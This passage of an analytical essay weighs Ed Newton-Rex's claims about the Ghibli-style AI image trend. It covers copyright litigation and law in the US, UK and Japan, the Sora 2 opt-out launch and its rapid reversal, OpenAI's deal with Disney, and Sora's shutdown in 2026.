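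EFF is also concerned about people who are not in court. *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (McSherry and Noble, 2026) lists researchers, artists, journalists and people with disabilities among those a narrower fair use doctrine would affect. In *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, a blog post from the week after the trend, giovanh (2025) grants that artists have a legitimate complaint but argues that a new right over training would have disastrous consequences.

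The precedent on facts is a serious problem for the dilution theory. But EFF's warning about ownership of styles is overstated, since the theory only applies to someone who has copied works and must justify the copying. EFF is more convincing when it says the theory would affect artists who use AI tools, because they could lose access to those tools even if their own pictures infringed nothing.

### The law in late 2026

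The only US appeals court ruling that clearly favours Newton-Rex's side concerns a different kind of AI. ROSS Intelligence copied summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a rival search tool. A trial judge rejected its fair use defence in February 2025. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025) notes that the judge expressly limited the ruling to AI that doesn't generate new content, but gave little guidance on why that mattered. The Third Circuit ruled against ROSS on 29 September 2026 and also distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The ruling supports the idea that copying to build a direct competitor is hard to defend as fair use, but it doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is such a competitor.

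The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November. On 1 September the US Department of Justice filed a statement supporting fair use. The department argues that licensing fees would leave the market to the largest technology companies, and that obstacles to AI development threaten national security. Sag wrote in a post about the statement that the department "Mostly Gets It Right". The statement does not bind the court, and it conflicts with much of the Copyright Office's report. These lawsuits are about text, so even a clear ruling would leave questions about images.

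In the UK, the High Court ruled largely for Stability AI in November 2025 in a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the UK. The judge held that Stable Diffusion was not itself an "infringing copy", because it did not store the photographs. Newton-Rex disagreed, arguing that the legal test was whether making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty received permission to appeal on this point in December 2025. The ruling did not make unlicensed training lawful in the UK, where the exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research. A week after the ruling, a German court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics, which Newton-Rex called a "big win for creatives".

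Studio Ghibli would probably find training harder to challenge in Japan. Japan's text and data mining exception allows copying for computer analysis without a licence, even for commercial use. It applies when the purpose is not to enjoy the expression in a work, and it excludes copying that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Official guidance from 2024 suggests that a developer could lose this protection by training a model to reproduce the expression of particular works, but not merely by imitating a style. However, TechnoLlama points out that a Japanese court could instead apply the law of the country where the training happened, probably the United States, which would bring the dispute back to fair use.

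### If every picture were licensed

Suppose a company hires a few hundred illustrators to paint original scenes with soft colours, rounded faces and huge summer clouds. The illustrators know what the pictures are for, accept the fee, and copy no Ghibli character or frame. The company trains a model only on these paintings and other licensed images. A user uploads a photo of a cat and gets a picture much like the Ghibli-style images of March 2025.

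The training could no longer be called theft. The theory of market dilution wouldn't help Ghibli either, because it concerns harm from copying somebody's work, and nobody would have copied Ghibli's. An illustrator who had refused to take part might lose as many commissions as before but would have no claim against the company.

This model should be acceptable under Newton-Rex's stated position. He wrote in 2023 that he could only support AI that doesn't exploit creators by training on their work without permission, and said in his talk, "I'm not arguing that AI should not exist." His own licensed music generator at Stability AI could also compete with musicians who had never agreed to a license. He could reply that licensing gives artists some bargaining power, since a company that has to pay for pictures must offer terms that enough of them will accept. Licensing helps the artists who sign,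 but a company would need only a few hundred willing illustrators to build a competitor to everyone else.

Some of his later comments suggest he would still object even if the work were licensed. In November 2025 he called it "sickening" that AI music was in the charts every week, and in February 2026 he complained about "slop replacing human artists" at the Olympics. These objections are partly about quality and people losing their place in the arts, which a licence doesn't fix. His disgust at users who enjoyed the thought of upsetting Miyazaki would also remain.

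## His predictions about protest and the weakening of copyright

In March 2025, Newton-Rex called the Ghibli trend a takeoff moment for protests against AI, which he expected to spread to more professions. On 3 October 2025, three days after OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2, he wrote that the company was wearing down respect for copyright and that "Ghibli was a trial run". His forecast about protest has been fairly accurate, although the trend probably had little to do with the protests that followed. His claim about copyright is partly about OpenAI's intentions, and other explanations fit later events better.

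### Protest before and after the trend

A "takeoff" in protest implies that protests would become larger or more frequent after March 2025 and continue after people lost interest in the pictures. People outside the arts would also have to join in. The trend would be partly responsible only if at least some of them were reacting to it.

There were already plenty of protests before the trend, and Newton-Rex, who predicted they would grow, was helping to organise them. On 25 February 2025, a month before the trend, he and more than 1,000 musicians released *Is This What We Want*, an almost silent album recorded in empty studios and performance spaces, to oppose a British government plan to change copyright law in favour of AI companies. The track titles together read "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies". Earlier that month, artists had called on the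 auction house Christie's to cancel a sale of AI art. In a post from 10 February, collected by LunarCrush, Newton-Rex wrote that people in AI had "hugely underestimated the anger among artists".

The best measurement of the reaction to the trend comes from *An insult to life itself*, a paper by Benton, Choi and Luo, three communication researchers at Montclair State University. They used Brandwatch, which collects social media posts and automatically classifies their sentiment, and found 129,000 posts about "Ghibli AI" between 21 March and 8 April 2025. There were 514.3% more negative posts than positive ones, or a little over six to one. The paper also gives the ratio as seven to one, which may be a slip. A split of 86% negative to 14% positive would produce the 514.3% figure, and 14% is about one post in seven.

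However, the tool identified joy more often than any other emotion. Benton and colleagues suggest that people may have disapproved of the pictures and still found them funny. The tool may also have mistaken some sarcastic jokes for joy, and the paper reports no check against human readers. The search term probably made the reaction look more hostile than it was, because people arguing about the trend had more reason to write "Ghibli AI" than people posting cartoons of their cats.

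The study shows that people argued about the trend a lot, but it can't show that protest took off, because it doesn't compare the reaction with an earlier controversy and it stops after two weeks. Posting a complaint is also much easier than organising an album or a lawsuit.

Organised opposition continued. On 2 November 2025 Newton-Rex wrote that the fightback by creatives had "gained massive momentum". His examples included the Australian government's refusal to create a copyright exception for AI training and Universal Music's settlement with the music generator Udio. A few days later he argued that anger was rising, citing a stronger reaction to Coca-Cola's AI-generated Christmas advert than the year before, but he gave no figures. The silent album came out on vinyl that month with an extra silent track by Paul McCartney. AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media* reports that The Chicks and 15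 others joined the songwriter Jason Isbell's class action against Suno, another music generator, on 24 November 2026. The suit is based on publicity and biometric privacy law and makes no copyright claims.

There are also signs of protest outside the arts. In February 2026 Newton-Rex shared a petition in which students and staff at California State University asked the university not to renew its ChatGPT contract. A month earlier, after X responded to a public outcry by stopping its chatbot Grok from undressing women in pictures, he wrote, "Protest works." These protesters were worried about education and sexual abuse, and would presumably have objected even without the Ghibli-style trend. Newton-Rex was right that protest would grow and reach other groups, but calling the trend the takeoff moment overstates its influence.

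### What happened with Sora 2

In his 3 October post, Newton-Rex wrote that he "increasingly" thought OpenAI was trying to "destroy the concept of copyright through desensitization". He argued that copyright lawsuits threatened the company's profits, so it released a tool knowing that people would use it to generate copyrighted material. That material would flood the internet, other companies would do the same as OpenAI, and millions of people would come to see it as normal.

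Sora 2 came out on 30 September as an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos. Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies* reported that OpenAI had tersely informed studios the week before of an opt-out policy, under which copyrighted characters could appear in videos unless their owners objected. TechnoLlama's *Sora 2 and the end of copyright as we know it* described the resulting videos, including ones of a Nazi SpongeBob and a shoplifting Pikachu. These videos carried much more legal risk than most of the Ghibli-style pictures because they showed protected characters.

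The policy lasted three days. Later on 3 October, Altman promised copyright owners in *Sora update #1* "more granular control over generation of characters", including the option to block it entirely. He compared this to the opt-in model that Sora already used for people's likenesses. He also said that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who wanted users to generate their characters.

Users noticed the change almost immediately. The Decoder's *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists* reported that Sora was apparently blocking prompts related to *South Park*. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that, eight days after the launch, people were complaining that Sora refused even public-domain characters.

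### Why OpenAI launched it this way

Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships, told Newcomer that the opt-out policy gave users creative freedom and that OpenAI had to keep up with competitors who were doing the same. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025), Che Chang, the general counsel, described a "thoughtful, deliberative process". He said the launch was "absolutely not a press stunt" in response to the law professor Ed Lee, who had accused OpenAI of seeking media coverage. Chang's denial doesn't rule out that OpenAI wanted people to get used to seeing copyrighted characters in AI videos.

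Outsiders had other theories. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Furor over Sora "opt out" for copyright owners* (2025) described a predictable pattern of provocative launches and uproar, starting with a ChatGPT voice in 2024 that sounded like Scarlett Johansson and continuing with the Ghibli pictures. TechnoLlama suggested that OpenAI might be relying on fair use, or on the US rule that protects online platforms from liability for what users upload if they remove it when the owner complains. That rule would explain an opt-out, although no court had applied it to a video generator. TechnoLlama also suggested that OpenAI might be hoping for political protection or simply want attention, but admitted to not knowing which theory was right.

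The entertainment lawyer Steven Stein gave a simpler explanation in TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI*. He said that AI companies think it better "to beg for forgiveness than ask for permission", and skip legal checks when they are racing for market share. This seems the most likely explanation because it accounts for both the loose launch and the quick retreat. A company determined to make infringement normal would probably have held out for longer than three days. On 17 October, Newton-Rex similarly criticised OpenAI for exploiting people's likenesses and copyrights "until they complain".

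The Ghibli trend may have been a trial run in a weaker sense. Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming* quotes Altman as saying, after the Sora launch, that video "felt more different to images than people expected". This suggests that people at OpenAI had used the reaction to images as a guide. The Ghibli pictures had brought in huge numbers of users with little legal trouble, so the company may have become bolder without having planned anything in March.

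### Whether people got used to it

Newton-Rex's claim can also be judged by the trend's effects, whatever OpenAI intended. If the Ghibli trend had worn down respect for copyright, the launch of Sora 2 should have met less resistance, but it met more. Studio Ghibli had stayed silent in March, whereas large copyright owners objected to Sora 2 within days. On 6 October, after Altman's announcement, the Motion Picture Association, the US film studios' trade body, still insisted in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the studios'.

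The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), a trade body that promotes Japanese media abroad and fights piracy, joined in later that month. GamesRadar's *Studio Ghibli, Square Enix, Bandai Namco and more Japanese companies demand OpenAI* lists Studio Ghibli as a member of CODA. In a written request on 27 October, CODA (2025) asked OpenAI not to train on its members' work without permission, and to respond sincerely to their complaints about Sora's output. It also argued that an opt-out could not work under Japanese law, because use generally requires permission in advance and an owner's late objection does not remove liability.

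Ordinary users, however, may well have become more relaxed about infringement while copyright owners became angrier. This would reconcile Newton-Rex's two predictions, which are otherwise in tension. The users who complained about Sora's new filters clearly wanted the characters back, but it is hard to say whether the Ghibli trend changed their attitude, since people were sharing unlicensed clips and fan art long before 2025.

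On 29 September, the day before the launch, Newton-Rex asked about OpenAI's opt-out, "If they get away with this what is the point of copyright law", but OpenAI mostly did not get away with it.

### The Disney deal

Newton-Rex made a more specific prediction on 1 October. He wrote that OpenAI was gambling on talking the big studios out of suing. He expected it to offer the studios its technology to cut production costs, and to stop users from generating the characters of any studio that opted out. He wondered whether any big studio would "stand up for the rest of the industry and sue anyway".

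Disney looked like a good candidate because it had sued the image generator Midjourney in June, along with Universal, and TheWrap reported that it had also written to OpenAI demanding that Sora exclude all its works. But on 11 December Disney (2025) announced a three-year agreement that would let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 of its characters, including some from Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. Disney would show some of the videos on its streaming service and become a major customer of OpenAI.

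Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, said "We'd rather participate than be disrupted by it" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Bob Iger says Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an 'opportunity'*). An expert quoted in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood* (Roytburg, 2025) thought OpenAI had made itself "indispensable".

This was a good prediction. OpenAI won over Disney, one of the studios most able to hurt it in court, and Disney became a customer. But Newton-Rex was wrong about the terms. He expected OpenAI to offer to exclude the studios' characters, but Disney agreed to let OpenAI use its characters.

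OpenAI's deal with Disney is some evidence against his theory of desensitisation, because OpenAI would not have needed a licence for Mickey Mouse if it had made copyright irrelevant. But the deal supports his worry about everyone else. Disney could threaten an expensive lawsuit and then negotiate, while an illustrator with a few hundred pictures online has no comparable bargaining power. McCallum (2025), in *Creative industries 'incredibly worried' about OpenAI-Disney deal*, reported "real concern" among members of a union for creative workers.

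### What became of Sora in 2026

On 24 March 2026, almost exactly a year after the Ghibli trend, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Disney were also ending their partnership. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

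Copyright does not seem to have been the main reason OpenAI shut down Sora. In *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (Engadget, 2026), OpenAI said that it was focusing its work as demand for computing power grew, and that the Sora team would continue with research for robotics. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, found that Sora used a massive amount of computing power without earning enough to justify it, and that industry sources thought it lagged behind competitors. The strict filters may have made the app less popular, but a product this expensive could have failed without them.

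OpenAI informed CODA of the closure on 27 March. CODA's *Receipt of Report from OpenAI Regarding the Termination of the "Sora2" Service* (2026) called the decision a milestone in its efforts to protect Japanese work. It did not say that OpenAI had agreed to CODA's main request, which was to stop training on its members' work. CODA warned that other companies offered similar video generators, and planned to investigate such services for the Japanese government.

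In August, Disney agreed to another licence, this time letting TikTok creators use existing footage from hundreds of its films and other titles, as 毕 (2026) reported in *Sora关门、TikTok开门，迪士尼IP授权"换轨"*.

Sora may return. In October, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) summarised a report that OpenAI was in talks with a startup that wanted to adapt the model for filmmakers. Its founders include the former Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead the Sora project. The two sides had not agreed whether the startup would receive the model's parameters. If it receives them, CODA's complaint about training will still apply, because OpenAI has already trained the model the startup would be building on.
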